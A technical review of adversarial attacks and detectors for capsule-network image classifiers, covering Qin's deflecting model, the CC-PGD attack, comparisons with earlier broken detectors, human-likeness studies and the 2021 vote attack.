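The earlier detector had trouble with the backgrounds of photographs, so Qin's team added background capsules to the last layer, alongside the class capsules. The background capsules are not used to choose the label. The decoder receives them together with the winning class capsule, while the other class capsules are set to zero. In a photograph of a dog on grass, the dog capsule can then encode the dog while the background capsules encode the grass.

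The risk in this design is that the background capsules may end up encoding the dog as well, because the reconstruction loss rewards accuracy whichever capsules the information comes from. The decoder could then reconstruct the image well from any class capsule, and a small reconstruction error would no longer be evidence that the label was right.

Qin's team also added a cycle-consistency loss, for which they ran the reconstruction back through the classifier during training. If r(x) is the reconstruction of an image x with label y, and L is the classification loss, the new term is

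L_cyc = L(r(x), y)

The loss is small when the network gives the reconstruction the same label as the original, so the decoder has to draw features that the classifier recognises. This doesn't remove the risk entirely, because the classifier would still label a dog drawn from background capsules alone as a dog, and the loss would be small.

### Three detectors

In the formulas below, w is the class of the winning capsule, and rₖ(x) is the image the decoder produces from class capsule k and the background capsules.

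The global threshold detector is the 2019 detector applied to the new network. It flags an image that is too far from its reconstruction:

‖r_w(x) − x‖₂ > θ

The same threshold has to serve images that are easy and hard to reconstruct, so an attack on an easy one can stay below it. The local best detector avoids this problem by comparing reconstructions of the same image. It flags the image if some other class capsule gives a closer reconstruction than the winning one:

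‖r_w(x) − x‖₂ > minₖ ‖rₖ(x) − x‖₂

The cycle-consistency detector runs the winning reconstruction back through the classifier, whose answer is f, and flags the image if the label changes:

f(r_w(x)) ≠ w

Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a cat so that the network labels it a dog, and the global threshold θ is 5. If the dog capsule's reconstruction is at a distance of 6 from the image, the global threshold detector flags the image. The attacker may reduce this distance to 4, but if the cat capsule's reconstruction is at a distance of 3, the local best detector flags the image. The attacker may then make the dog capsule's reconstruction the closest of all, but it may be close only because it still shows a cat, drawn mostly from the background capsules. In that case the classifier labels the reconstruction a cat and the cycle-consistency detector flags the image, which covers the weakness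 that background capsules introduce.

The system flags an image if any of its three detectors does, so their false alarms add up. Only the global threshold detector can be adjusted, through its threshold θ, which has to be high enough that the three detectors together flag only 5% of clean images.

### The CC-PGD attack

Qin's team designed an adaptive attack, CC-PGD, which extends the two-stage R-PGD attack that Qin and colleagues had used on the earlier detector. One stage changes the image to lower the classification loss for the target label t, as in ordinary targeted PGD. The other stage changes it to get past the detectors, by lowering a weighted sum of three losses:

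α₁ ‖r_t(x′) − x′‖₂ + α₂ L_best + α₃ L(r_t(x′), t)

x′ is the altered image. The first term brings the image and its reconstruction closer, and the last makes the classifier give the reconstruction the target label. L_best is a loss directed at the local best detector.

Qin's team set the weights to 1, 0 and 20. They gave L_best a weight of zero because including it weakened the attack, so CC-PGD has no loss aimed directly at one of the three detectors. It still helps evade that detector somewhat, though indirectly, because a closer reconstruction from the target's capsule is more likely to be the closest of all the capsules' reconstructions.

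### Results on SVHN and CIFAR-10

The attacks were white-box and targeted. The main results were:

| | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 96.5% | 92.6% |
| Success rate of PGD | 96.0% | 49.3% |
| Success rate of CC-PGD | 69.0% | 46.8% |

On SVHN, where the network used a single round of routing, having to evade the detectors lowered the attack's success rate by 27 points. Having to evade the 2019 detector had also lowered the success rate on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 the drop was only 2.5 points, so most of the attack's failures there came from the difficulty of changing the label.

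On CIFAR-10, CC-PGD had a success rate of 46.8% and, at a false positive rate of 5%, an undetected rate of 28.9%. Out of 1,000 attacked images, 532 did not get the label the attacker wanted, 179 got it but were flagged, and 289 got it and were not flagged. About 62% of the successful attacks (28.9/46.8) therefore went undetected.

The three detectors together missed more successful attacks than they caught. The undetected rate is low mainly because 532 attacks failed. If a better attack made those succeed, and they escaped detection as often as the current successes, the rate would rise to about 62%. The actual figure could be lower, since successes that are harder to achieve might also be easier to detect, but the undetected rate still depends heavily on how often the attack succeeds.

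### The comparison with two earlier detectors

Qin's team compared their 28.9% undetected rate on CIFAR-10 with 97.8% and 98.4% for two other detectors. The first, from *The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019), is a statistical test that adds random noise to an image and measures how the logits change. Common attacks move an image into a small region of the wrong class surrounded by the right one, so noise tends to push the logits back towards the right class. Roth and colleagues reported detecting 99% of PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 with fewer than 1% false positives.

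In *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019), Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran built the other detector, a small neural network that reads the same logits with and without noise, and broke both detectors with an attack they called logit mimicry. They averaged the logits of clean images in each class, again with and without noise, and then altered an image until its logits matched the averages for the target class. The two detectors missed 97.8% and 98.4% of these attacks.

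Hosseini and colleagues also tried weaker attacks, so it is possible to follow the two detectors as the attacks improved. All the attacks were targeted PGD at a bound of 8/255 and changed the label on more than 99% of images. The table gives the share that each detector missed at a false positive rate of 5%, for the noise level at which both detectors did best against the final attack:

| Loss used in the attack | Statistical test | Neural network detector |
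|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner loss | 0.1% | 0% |
| The same loss, averaged over noisy copies | 51.2% | 6.5% |
| Logit mimicry | 97.8% | 98.4% |

Roth and colleagues had themselves suggested attacking their test by averaging over noisy copies. An evaluation using only that attack would have given the neural network detector an undetected rate of 6.5%, far better than the capsule system's 28.9%. CC-PGD likewise comes from the designers of the defence it was used to test, whereas logit mimicry was developed specifically to break these two detectors. The comparison therefore shows only that the capsule system did better against its own designers' attack than the two detectors did against the attack that broke them.

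Tramèr and colleagues independently broke Roth's test by copying the logits of a single real image from the target class. They explained that earlier attacks had failed because PGD makes the network unusually confident and the Carlini-Wagner attack leaves the image unusually close to a decision boundary, both of which the test could detect. Copying a real image's logits avoids both effects.

This trick would probably not defeat the capsule system without changes. If an attacker makes a cat picture produce the same capsule outputs as a real picture of a dog, the decoder will reconstruct the dog. The reconstruction will pass the cycle-consistency check but will be far from the input cat, so the global threshold detector should flag it. Comparing the reconstruction with the input pixels is a strength of the design, because an attacker has to do more than imitate the network's internal activity.

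### Why PGD failed on half the images

Qin's team did not train their capsule network on adversarial images, yet PGD made it assign the target label to fewer than half of the CIFAR-10 images, which is unusual. Hosseini and colleagues attacked an ordinary 56-layer CNN with almost the same clean accuracy (92.7%, compared with 92.6% for the capsule model), and 50 steps of targeted PGD changed its label on nearly every image.

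Either the capsule network was much more robust than an ordinary CNN, or misleading gradients made the attack less effective. The Carlini-Wagner result suggests the second explanation. The attack succeeded on only 78.0% of CIFAR-10 images, and Qin's team stated no limit on its distortion. If there was no limit, its failure to reach 100% is one of the signs of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues listed.

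Qin's team did make two checks that count in their favour. They checked that CC-PGD had converged, whereas several of the attacks used to compare capsules with CNNs probably stopped too soon. They also ran it at large perturbation bounds, where a working attack should succeed on almost every image. Some of the designers whose defences Tramèr and colleagues broke had done neither. The designers of k-Winners Take All, for example, ran their attacks for only 20 to 40 steps and published no plot of accuracy against distortion.

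These checks can catch a badly broken attack but are less useful for finding one that is merely weak. Convergence means only that the attack has stopped improving its loss. It may be stuck in a poor local optimum, or the loss may be a poor measure of success. An attack can also succeed at a large perturbation bound, where many adversarial examples exist, and still miss the few that exist at a small one.

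Tramèr and colleagues broke k-Winners Take All, a defence in which each layer keeps only its largest outputs, so the loss jumps even when the image barely changes. Running PGD for 400 steps did not solve this, because each gradient was valid only in a tiny region. They instead averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points near the image, which reduced the accuracy of the adversarially trained version from a reported 50% to 0.16%.

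The other defence combined several networks using an error-correcting code. It squashed each network's output into the range 0 to 1, then applied logarithms and a softmax, which made the gradients numerically unstable. Tramèr and colleagues removed the squashing and one of the logarithms and switched to the Carlini-Wagner loss. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from a reported 57% to below 20%, and repeated attacks targeting every wrong class brought it below 5%. A capsule network also squashes its outputs, so attacking the values before that step would be a natural test of the deflecting model.

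### One target out of nine

A CC-PGD attack counted as a success only if the network gave the image one particular wrong label. An attack meant to get a cat labelled as a ship counted as a failure if the network labelled it as a dog, even if no detector flagged the image. Someone defending a real system would care about both errors, but Qin's team, unlike most designers of defences, reported only targeted attacks.

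It is possible to work out how much this could matter. CIFAR-10 has nine wrong classes for each image. If the undetected rate is 28.9% for a target drawn at random, then on average 2.6 of the nine targets would work for each image. These successes might all fall on the same easily fooled images, for which every target works. An attacker who tried all nine would then still get only 28.9% of images past the system. If the nine attempts were independent, at least one would work on

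1 − (1 − 0.289)⁹ ≈ 95%

of images. They are certainly not independent, because some images are harder to attack than others, so the true figure is probably somewhere between these two. But the published result is compatible with both.

A multi-targeted attack tries each wrong class in turn. Tramèr and colleagues used it repeatedly, in one case against a defence especially similar to the deflecting model. That defence, *Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, used a separate adversarially trained detector for each class. The original paper had reported an adaptive attack and shown that changing an image without limit to satisfy one detector produced a recognisable picture of that detector's class. Tramèr and colleagues at first expected the defence to hold.

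They then noticed that the designers' attack raised the scores of all the wrong classes' detectors, although an attacker needs to satisfy only the detector for the predicted class. They chose one target class, altered the image until the classifier gave that label by a small margin, and then worked only on that class's detector. They repeated this for all nine wrong classes and kept the best result. At a false positive rate of 5%, the defence's accuracy fell from 30% to 11%. The accuracy of a second version, which used the detectors themselves as the classifier, fell from 55% to 37%. The defence still had some robustness, but the designers' evaluation had overstated it considerably, even though their adaptive attack was well designed. The attacked images' resemblance to the target class had not been reliable evidence that the reported robustness was accurate.

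Athalye and colleagues similarly recommended that evaluators combine different kinds of attack by counting an image as broken if any attack breaks it, instead of averaging each attack over all images and reporting the most successful one. The 28.9% does not include images that CC-PGD fails to break but another attack might.

### Goals that pull against each other

The loss that Qin's team dropped may have failed more because of the attack than because of the detector. In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) studied why attacks on both a classifier and a detector so often fail. Such attacks usually add the two losses together with a fixed weight. This can lead to what Bryniarski's team called perturbation waste, in which the attack keeps making an image look more innocent to a detector it has already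 fooled, while the classifier still gives the correct label. This uses up part of the limited amount by which the attacker may change each pixel.

The best weight may change during the attack, since the attacker may need to concentrate first on the classifier and later on the detector. It also differs from image to image.

Selective gradient descent, one of two remedies Bryniarski and colleagues proposed, works on one goal at a time. Each step lowers the detector's score if the network already gives the target label, and the classification loss otherwise, so the two losses don't have to be weighted against each other.

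This can still go in circles when the two gradients point in nearly opposite directions, because each step undoes the last. Orthogonal projected gradient descent removes the part of each step that would affect the other goal. Let a be the gradient of the classification loss and b the gradient of the detector's score. When the attacker works on the classifier, the step follows

a − ((a · b) / ‖b‖²) b

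If a = (1, 0) and b = (−0.6, 0.8), their dot product is −0.6, so moving against a to fool the classifier would raise the detector's score. The formula gives (0.64, 0.48), which is at right angles to b. A small step against this direction leaves the detector's score unchanged and still makes 64% as much progress on the classifier. When the attacker works on the detector, a and b swap places.

*Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024), a paper on training detectors to resist attack, still presents the orthogonal method as a way to evade detectors. Both papers appear to swap the two gradients in the projection formula, but Bryniarski and colleagues explain in words that the result should be perpendicular to the other gradient.

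They tested the orthogonal method on four detectors that nobody had yet broken, and the selective method on the first three of them:

- The honeypot defence plants weaknesses in the network that attacks are likely to find, then flags images that exploit them.
- Dense Layer Analysis uses a second network to look for unusual activity in the classifier's hidden layers.
- The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector compares the classifier with a second one that sees a transformed version of the image.
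- The steganalysis detector looks for unusual differences between neighbouring pixels.

Their measure was the share of targeted attacks that succeed and escape at a false positive rate of 5%, which is the same quantity as the 28.9% for the capsule system. The table compares the rates from the original evaluations with those of the new attacks, using the better one wherever Bryniarski and colleagues ran both:

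| Detector | Original evaluation | New attack, ε = 0.01 | New attack, ε = 0.031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | at most 13% | 83% | 100% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency | at most 9% | 93% | 100% |
| Steganalysis | 3% | 99% | 100% |

All four detectors started with lower undetected rates than the capsule system and ended at 100% at the usual CIFAR-10 bound. The capsule system would not necessarily do the same. Dense Layer Analysis was originally tested with five standard attacks, whereas Qin's team built an adaptive one, so their 28.9% may be more accurate. Bryniarski and colleagues also attacked their own reimplementation of the steganalysis detector, which used a neural network in place of the original classifier.

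CC-PGD avoids part of the problem by handling the classifier and the detectors in separate stages. But its second stage adds up losses for different detectors with fixed weights, which can cause perturbation waste. A selective attack would use the loss against the local best detector only on images where another capsule's reconstruction is closer than the target's. This loss weakened CC-PGD on average, but it might strengthen the attack on those images.

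Neither method is always better. On Dense Layer Analysis at the smaller bound, the selective attack succeeded on 83% of images and the orthogonal attack on 37%. Bryniarski and colleagues warned against applying their methods blindly, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that attackers must design each attack by hand for the defence it targets.

Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defences and found that simpler attacks often worked better on the complicated ones. The defence most similar to the capsule system was a generative classifier that scored each class partly by how well it could reconstruct the input. The score had four parts, and a separate detector rejected images with unusual class probabilities. They found that only one part of the score differed much between classes, and it was not the reconstruction error. PGD on that part alone reduced accuracy to below 5% on MNIST and CIFAR-10.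 Although the attack ignored the detector, the detector flagged only 20% of the MNIST images and 10% of the CIFAR-10 images. On MNIST, after removing the classifier's randomness, they needed only to run this attack and stop at the first image that also passed the detector.

Another defence used two checks that seemed to conflict: the network's answer had to be stable under noise, and the image had to be close enough to a decision boundary for a short attack to change its label. Its designers tested it with an attack based on a sum of four losses. Tramèr and colleagues instead made an image that the network misclassified with high confidence, then searched the straight line between it and the original for a point that passed both checks. They reduced the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to zero, and the defence detected none of their images. There is no record of a comparable attack on the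 deflecting model.

### Detection at ε and classification at ε/2

Researchers can also judge a detector's results without attacking it. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a robust detector for changes of size ε can be turned into a classifier that is equally robust to changes of half that size. Researchers have tested robust classifiers much more thoroughly than detectors, so they have a better idea of which classifier results are plausible.

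The detector in this theorem is a classifier that may also reject an image. It is robust on a clean image x if it labels x correctly without rejecting it, and if it either rejects or correctly labels every image within ε of x. Suppose an attacker has changed x by at most ε/2, giving x̂. The new classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it accepts the image, output its label.
2. If it rejects the image, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and output the label of that image.

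The search always finds an image, because x is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is within ε/2 of x̂, which is within ε/2 of x, so the image is within ε of x. Because the detector is robust on x and accepts the image, it labels the image correctly. The same argument appears in coding theory, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

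The search would take far too long in practice because it covers every image in a high-dimensional region. But it needs no extra training data, and Tramèr argued that a lack of data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. A detector that implies a classifier far better than any known one should therefore raise suspicion. Twelve of the 14 published detectors he checked implied such a classifier. For one, the claimed accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 75% against L2 changes of up to 2.9, while the best classifier reached only 30% against changes half that size.

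Tramèr also proved the converse, that a robust classifier at ε/2 gives an inefficient robust detector at ε. Certified defences, which have a mathematical guarantee of robustness, fit this pattern closely. On CIFAR-10, one certified detector had 37% accuracy at 8/255, and a certified classifier had 39% at 4/255.

For detectors whose designers had not measured robustness in his sense, Tramèr added three error rates: clean images that the detector flags, attacks that it misses, and clean images that the classifier gets wrong. This sum is not valid for the deflecting model's CIFAR-10 results, because the theorem counts an image as lost if the attacker can obtain any wrong label without detection, while the model's 28.9% rate of missed attacks counts only one chosen label per image. Adding the rates anyway would give 5% + 28.9% + 7.4% = 41.3%, and so a robust accuracy of at least 58.7%. If an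 attacker who tried all nine wrong labels got through on 95% of images, the sum would exceed 100% and give no useful lower bound on robust accuracy.

An image on which the targeted attack escaped detection is not robust, so the targeted figure only shows that accuracy in Tramèr's sense is no more than 71.1%. At the usual bound of 8/255, this should be compared with the accuracy of classifiers at 4/255, the best of which reached about 79% in 2021. The deflecting model's result therefore does not imply an implausible breakthrough. This is weak support for the model, however, because Roth's test also stayed below 79%, with an implied accuracy of 66% by Tramèr's estimate, and two teams had already broken that test.

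### No published attack from outside

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct attack on the three-detector deflecting model. The closest is Gu and colleagues' vote attack, which they tested on the original CapsNet with the single detection threshold from 2019. The 2022 survey *Learning with Capsules* covers the vote attack but no attack on the deflecting model.

*An Evasion Attack against Stacked Capsule Autoencoder* (2020) describes an attack on a different capsule model, which learns to group parts into objects without labels. The attack finds the object capsules that respond to an image's original category and changes the image step by step until they respond less. It fooled the classifiers built on that model, but the model has neither background capsules nor the three detectors. Designers of more recent capsule networks have mostly tested their own models, as Hu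 and colleagues did in 2025. The 28.9% therefore still rests on the attack Qin's team designed themselves.

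## Whether deflected images show human-like vision

Hinton's group did not regard every attack that escaped their detectors as a failure. In a deflected attack, they argued, the network is right to give the image the target label, because that is what the image now shows. Over three papers between 2018 and 2020, they turned this into an argument about how capsule networks see:

1. Attacks that fool the capsule network and escape detection often produce images that look like the target class.
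2. An image that people label as the target class is not adversarial, because the network agrees with them.
3. The network must therefore rely on features that people also use.

Deflected images that look like the target class are not adversarial by definition, because people must still see the original class in an adversarial image. *Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2019), which compares neural networks with human vision, likewise doesn't count an image as a successful attack if people and the targeted model give it the same label. Human labellers have to judge how often deflected images look like the target. Even if all of them did, the conclusion about the classifier's features could be false, because something other than those features might force the attacker to produce images that look like the target.

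### How the argument developed

Frosst and colleagues first made the argument in 2018. They ran R-BIM, their attack on both the classifier and the detector, on ten random SVHN images with 0 as the target label. After 100 steps, several images looked like zeros. They inferred that the attack's gradient was aligned with the data manifold, the set of images that could plausibly belong to the dataset. On Fashion-MNIST, they made trousers the target and showed a random selection of successful attacks. Only the images made against the capsule model looked like trousers, and no attack on that model turned a shoe into trousers.

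After 100 steps R-BIM had almost no limit on distortion, so it could unsurprisingly produce a zero. The comparison with the CNNs is more informative, because the attacks on them were equally unconstrained on Fashion-MNIST but didn't produce trousers. Those attacks must have got past both the CNN and its decoder with changes that meant little to people.

Qin and colleagues capped the perturbation at 25/255, about a tenth of the brightness range, and again made 0 the target on SVHN. They showed a random sample of images that had fooled each network and escaped detection. Many of those made against the capsule network looked like zeros, which they said rarely happens with an ordinary CNN. From this resemblance, which they judged themselves, they concluded that the features in capsule networks are closer to human perception. They also noted that a detector is arguably right to accept an image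 that looks like a 0 and is classified as 0, so the undetected rate may overstate the detector's failures.

Synced (2019) reported on a talk in which Frosst presented the deflecting model. He said he believed the approach leads to models that classify images more like humans do, and that it forces an attacker to make images that semantically resemble the target class.

### Similar classes were easier to confuse

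For their second piece of evidence, Qin and colleagues ran R-PGD on Fashion-MNIST and plotted the success rate for every combination of original and target class. A network with human-like vision should mistake a shirt for a T-shirt more readily than a bag for a sweater. On the capsule network, the success rates varied widely and were highest for classes that look alike. On both CNNs, they varied much less and did not follow visual similarity.

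Part of this difference follows from the overall success rates. When nearly every attack works, nearly every pair of classes has a high success rate, whatever features the network uses. At almost the same bound, targeted R-PGD succeeded on 53.7% of images against the capsule network and 94.6% against CNN+R. If success rates average p across class pairs, their standard deviation can be at most √(p(1 − p)), which is 50 percentage points for the capsule network and 23 for CNN+R.

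A fairer test would lower the bound for the CNNs until about half the attacks on them succeeded, and then compare the patterns. The CNNs might also confuse shirts with T-shirts first, because similar classes tend to share most of their pixels. A crude classifier that compared each image with stored examples pixel by pixel would probably do the same. One would expect the capsule network's pattern from human-like vision, but also from any classifier under an attack that only sometimes succeeds.

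### What people saw in the attacked images

In 2020, Qin's team used Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to have five people label each of 1,500 SVHN images. The attacks could change each colour value by up to 16/255. Among black-box attacks that produced the target label in the network and escaped detection, people also gave the target label to 69.7% of those on the deflecting capsule model, compared with 14.3% of those on a plain CNN.

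This large gap is the best evidence for deflection, and it makes it hard to dismiss the resemblance as wishful thinking by the model's designers. But the 69.7% covers only images that got the target label and evaded the detectors. Only 37.0% of black-box CC-PGD attempts on SVHN produced the target label, and the detectors caught some of those. Of every 100 attempts, therefore, at most about 26 were deflected and at most about 11 were real adversarial examples, which fooled the network and the detectors but not people.

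In a black-box attack, an image made on a substitute network fools the attacked network only if both respond to the same change. Successful changes are therefore more likely to involve features of the digits than quirks of one network. Attacks on several ordinary CNNs at once also tend to put recognisable parts of the target class into the image. The need to transfer between networks may have contributed to the resemblance, but it is unlikely to explain a gap of 55 percentage points.

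The bound of ε = 16/255 is large enough to change which digit some images show. An attacker can brighten dark strokes by 16 levels and darken the background by 16, which closes a gap of 32. That may be enough to erase one digit or draw another in a dim or faded photograph of a house number, but not in a sharp photograph of a black digit on a white wall. Low-contrast photographs, on which the network had little chance of keeping the original label, may therefore be overrepresented among the successful attacks. Sorting the 1,500 images by contrast would show how much this matters.

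The resemblance to the target class was much less consistent on CIFAR-10, as Qin's team reported. The examples they displayed were selected ones made at ε = 25/255, about three times the usual bound for that dataset. The difficulty with photographs is unsurprising, since turning a cat into a ship takes more than moving a few strokes. No comparable human study shows how many of the 28.9% of CIFAR-10 attacks that succeeded and escaped detection were deflected, so all of them have to count as failures of the defence.

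### Why resemblance might not come from the capsules

The detectors alone could produce the resemblance. CC-PGD moves the image towards the decoder's reconstruction for the target class, and the distance threshold then removes images that did not move far enough. A classifier that relies on patterns meaningless to people could still yield images that look like the target class if it were paired with a good enough decoder.

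An attack on a plain CNN doesn't have to meet this requirement, so the gap between 69.7% and 14.3% could be due to the decoder and detectors as much as the capsules. The 2019 images are some evidence against this, because Qin and colleagues also attacked CNNs with decoders, and those images seldom looked like the target. Perhaps a CNN's decoder can redraw the original digit from the wrong class's neurons more easily than a capsule network's decoder can. That would be an advantage of capsules, but it would come from what the decoder can draw rather than which features the classifier uses. Asking people to label attacks on CNN+CR would have separated the effect of the capsules from that of the decoder and detectors.

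In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found that attacks on adversarially trained CNNs also make images look more like the target class. This property is now called perceptually aligned gradients, because the gradient with respect to the pixels forms shapes that people recognise. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) found that the internal features of these networks also correspond better to what people see. Adversarial training probably has these effects because the attacks make faint patterns unreliable, so the network has to depend on larger structures such as outlines.

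Adversarially trained CNNs have no capsules, routing or decoder. If attacks on them look like the target class as often as attacks on the deflecting model do, then deflection is a general property of networks that resist small input changes and provides little evidence about capsules. The Mechanical Turk study didn't test this because it included no adversarially trained CNN, and the plain CNN it did include was a weak baseline.

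The study also relies on human labels, although it does not use them to choose its bound. Researchers use a small ε because they assume that people's labels stay the same within it. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), by Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, shows that this assumption can fail at standard bounds. They made small changes to MNIST digits that altered the class people saw, but networks trained or certified to be robust kept the original label, which was now wrong.

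This supports Qin's team on one point, because not every change of label within the bound should count as an error. But it also weakens their conclusion. If some images within the bound around an original look like the target class, any accurate classifier may give them the target label, including a plain CNN. A CNN is distinctive because an attacker can also fool it with nearby images that look unchanged to people. The case for human-like features therefore depends on the absence of such images around the capsule network. An attack that ends in a target-like image does not establish that, because gradient descent finds one image that works and may miss others. At least some do exist, since people did not give the target label to 30.3% of the successful, undetected images in the human study.

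### Controversial stimuli

Golan and colleagues tested human likeness without a perturbation bound. They made images, called controversial stimuli, to which two networks give incompatible labels. At least one network must be wrong about each image, and people's answers show which. The researchers don't need to know the correct label when they make an image.

Suppose A should see a 7 and B a 3. If p_A(7) is the probability that A assigns to a 7 being present, the image's score is

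c = min{ p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7) }

Because the score is the minimum of four terms, it is high only when all four conditions hold. If A gives 0.9 for a 7 and 0.1 for a 3, while B gives 0.8 for a 3 and 0.3 for a 7, the four terms are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the score is 0.7. Golan and colleagues started from random noise and changed the pixels to raise the score, generally looking for images that scored at least 0.75.

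Starting from noise makes gradient masking obvious, because a network with useless gradients would never reach a confident answer. On MNIST, Golan and colleagues also estimated gradients by changing pixel values and measuring the effect. They began with changes as large as the full brightness range and halved them repeatedly, which helps the search across an uneven surface.

Their nine MNIST models included two versions of the 2017 capsule network. The original predicts the label from the capsule lengths. In the other version, the decoder reconstructs the image ten times, once from each class capsule, and each class is scored by how closely its reconstruction matches the input. They divided each reconstruction error by the squared difference between the input and the average training image, to remove a bias towards blank images. This version uses reconstructions to choose the label, whereas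 the detectors use them only to reject an image. The reconstruction-based version misclassified 0.29% of test digits, compared with 0.24% for the original.

The set also included the analysis-by-synthesis model from *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018). For each digit, the model has a separate variational autoencoder, a network that learns to generate images from a short list of numbers. To classify an image, the model searches each autoencoder for the numbers that best account for the image, then picks the digit whose autoencoder gives it the highest likelihood. Qin and colleagues described this as roughly the reverse of their own method, because it generates first and classifies afterwards.

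Thirty people rated 720 controversial images, 20 for each pair of models, and 100 ordinary MNIST digits. For every image, they rated the chance that each digit was present, from 0% to 100% in five steps. They could rate several digits highly, or none, so they did not have to find a digit in noise. This precaution is useful because people who have to choose between labels can often guess the one a network preferred, even for images that look meaningless.

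Golan and colleagues then calculated the correlation between each model's probabilities and each person's ratings. A correlation of 1 would mean that they rise and fall exactly together, and 0 would mean no linear relation. The averages over all thirty people were:

| Model | All images | Controversial images | Ordinary digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis by synthesis | 0.699 | 0.671 | 0.779 |
| Capsule network, label from reconstructions | 0.643 | 0.566 | 0.912 |
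| Gaussian density model | 0.632 | 0.621 | 0.675 |
| CNN, adversarially trained under an L2 bound | 0.623 | 0.565 | 0.887 |
| CNN, trained with non-digits as well | 0.592 | 0.498 | 0.918 |
| Predictive coding network | 0.567 | 0.490 | 0.921 |
| Capsule network, label from capsule lengths | 0.541 | 0.439 | 0.921 |
| CNN, adversarially trained under an L∞ bound | 0.538 | 0.459 | 0.890 |
| CNN | 0.516 | 0.434 | 0.919 |

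The Gaussian density model scores an image by how close it is to the training images of each digit, and the predictive coding network is a recurrent classifier.

On controversial images, the original capsule network matched people's judgements barely better than the plain CNN did (0.439 against 0.434). This is the clearest evidence that capsules alone do not produce human-like vision. When Golan and colleagues paired the capsule network with the predictive coding network, the resulting images had more structure than those from other pairs of ordinary classifiers, but people still could not recognise most of them.

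Taking the label from the reconstructions raised the correlation to 0.566. When this version of the capsule network disagreed with a model trained only to map images to labels, the resulting image was almost always recognisable as the digit chosen from the reconstructions. The capsules therefore hold information that people would recognise, as expected after training them to redraw images, but the network doesn't make full use of it when it chooses a label by capsule length. This fits the suspicion that attackers had to draw the target class more because of the decoder and the detectors than because of the classifier.

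Even so, the improved capsule network only matched a CNN adversarially trained under an L2 bound, at 0.565. This comparison was missing from the Mechanical Turk study, which used a different kind of image. The result suggests that adversarial training can bring a CNN about as close to human judgements as reconstructions bring a capsule network. Adversarial training does not always help this much, since the CNN trained under an L∞ bound scored only 0.459.

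Analysis by synthesis matched people's judgements of controversial images better than both capsule versions did. When it disagreed with the reconstruction version or the Gaussian model, people mostly gave the same answer as analysis by synthesis. Because it has a separate network for each digit, Golan and colleagues tested whether that separation explained its success. They trained ten separate CNNs, one per digit, and saw no sign that the separation made a CNN more human-like. Analysis by synthesis also kept its ranking when they made the controversial images from real digits instead of noise, a test a little closer to an ordinary attack.

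None of the nine models predicted people's ratings as well as the average of the other participants did, so even the best model fell short of human-like vision. Analysis by synthesis was clearly worse than the capsule networks on ordinary digits, scoring 0.779 against their 0.912 and 0.921, so a model can be more human-like than others on strange images but less so on familiar ones.

The experiment does not show how much the capsules themselves contributed, because Golan and colleagues did not test a CNN with a decoder. One such network, CNN+CR, might have gained just as much from having its label read from reconstructions. The experiment also used only one trained copy of each network, and another copy might have ranked differently. It did not include the deflecting model.

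A second experiment, on CIFAR-10 photographs, compared ordinary and adversarially trained CNNs but included no capsule network. On controversial images, two adversarially trained networks had correlations of 0.340 and 0.337 with people's ratings, about twice the 0.162 of an ordinary CNN. The best model overall was a hybrid that learns both to label images and to estimate how likely they are. Its correlation on the controversial images was 0.351, not significantly higher than those of the adversarially trained networks. So on photographs too, a CNN can become considerably more human-like without capsules.

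In an interview with Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, one of the researchers concluded that human vision combines fast recognition with generative computation, in which the visual system works out what could have produced the image. This agrees with the intuition behind checking a label by redrawing the input, but it gives no particular reason to use capsules for the redrawing.

### A later defence with recognisable perturbations

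The same kind of evidence reappeared in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024), which describes a classifier that combines predictions from several of its layers and from noisy copies of the image at several resolutions. The paper reported high robust accuracy, and attacks on the classifier produced patterns that people could recognise as the target class. *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2024) re-evaluated the classifier and found that its randomness and its way of combining predictions masked the gradients. Standard adaptive techniques removed most of the reported robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Attacks can therefore produce recognisable perturbations even when a network is not robust. Masked gradients may hide the small, meaningless changes that would fool the network, so that the attack finds only large, visible changes that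 resemble the target class.

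## The vote attack of 2021

Most researchers who attacked capsule networks used methods designed for CNNs to target the capsule lengths. At ICLR in 2021, Gu and colleagues presented the first attack designed for networks that route votes. It bypasses the routing and attacks the votes directly. On CIFAR-10, it reduced a capsule network's robust accuracy to 4.83%, compared with 17.3% under ordinary PGD, leaving little of the network's apparently substantial advantage.

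### What an ordinary attack does to the votes

Gu and colleagues first examined the internals of a capsule network under attack. They trained the network with dynamic routing on CIFAR-10, using ResNet18, an 18-layer CNN, to produce its 1,024 primary capsules. Each primary capsule casts a vote of 16 numbers for each of the ten classes. The network labelled 92.8% of clean test images correctly. An output attack, which ran PGD on the lengths of the output capsules, reduced accuracy to 17.3%.

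On clean and attacked images, they measured the cosine of the angle between each vote and the output capsule of the same class. The cosine is positive if the vote supports the output, negative if it opposes it, and zero if the two are at right angles. It matters because the length of a class's weighted sum, before squashing, is

‖sⱼ‖ = Σᵢ cᵢⱼ ‖ûᵢⱼ‖ cos θᵢⱼ

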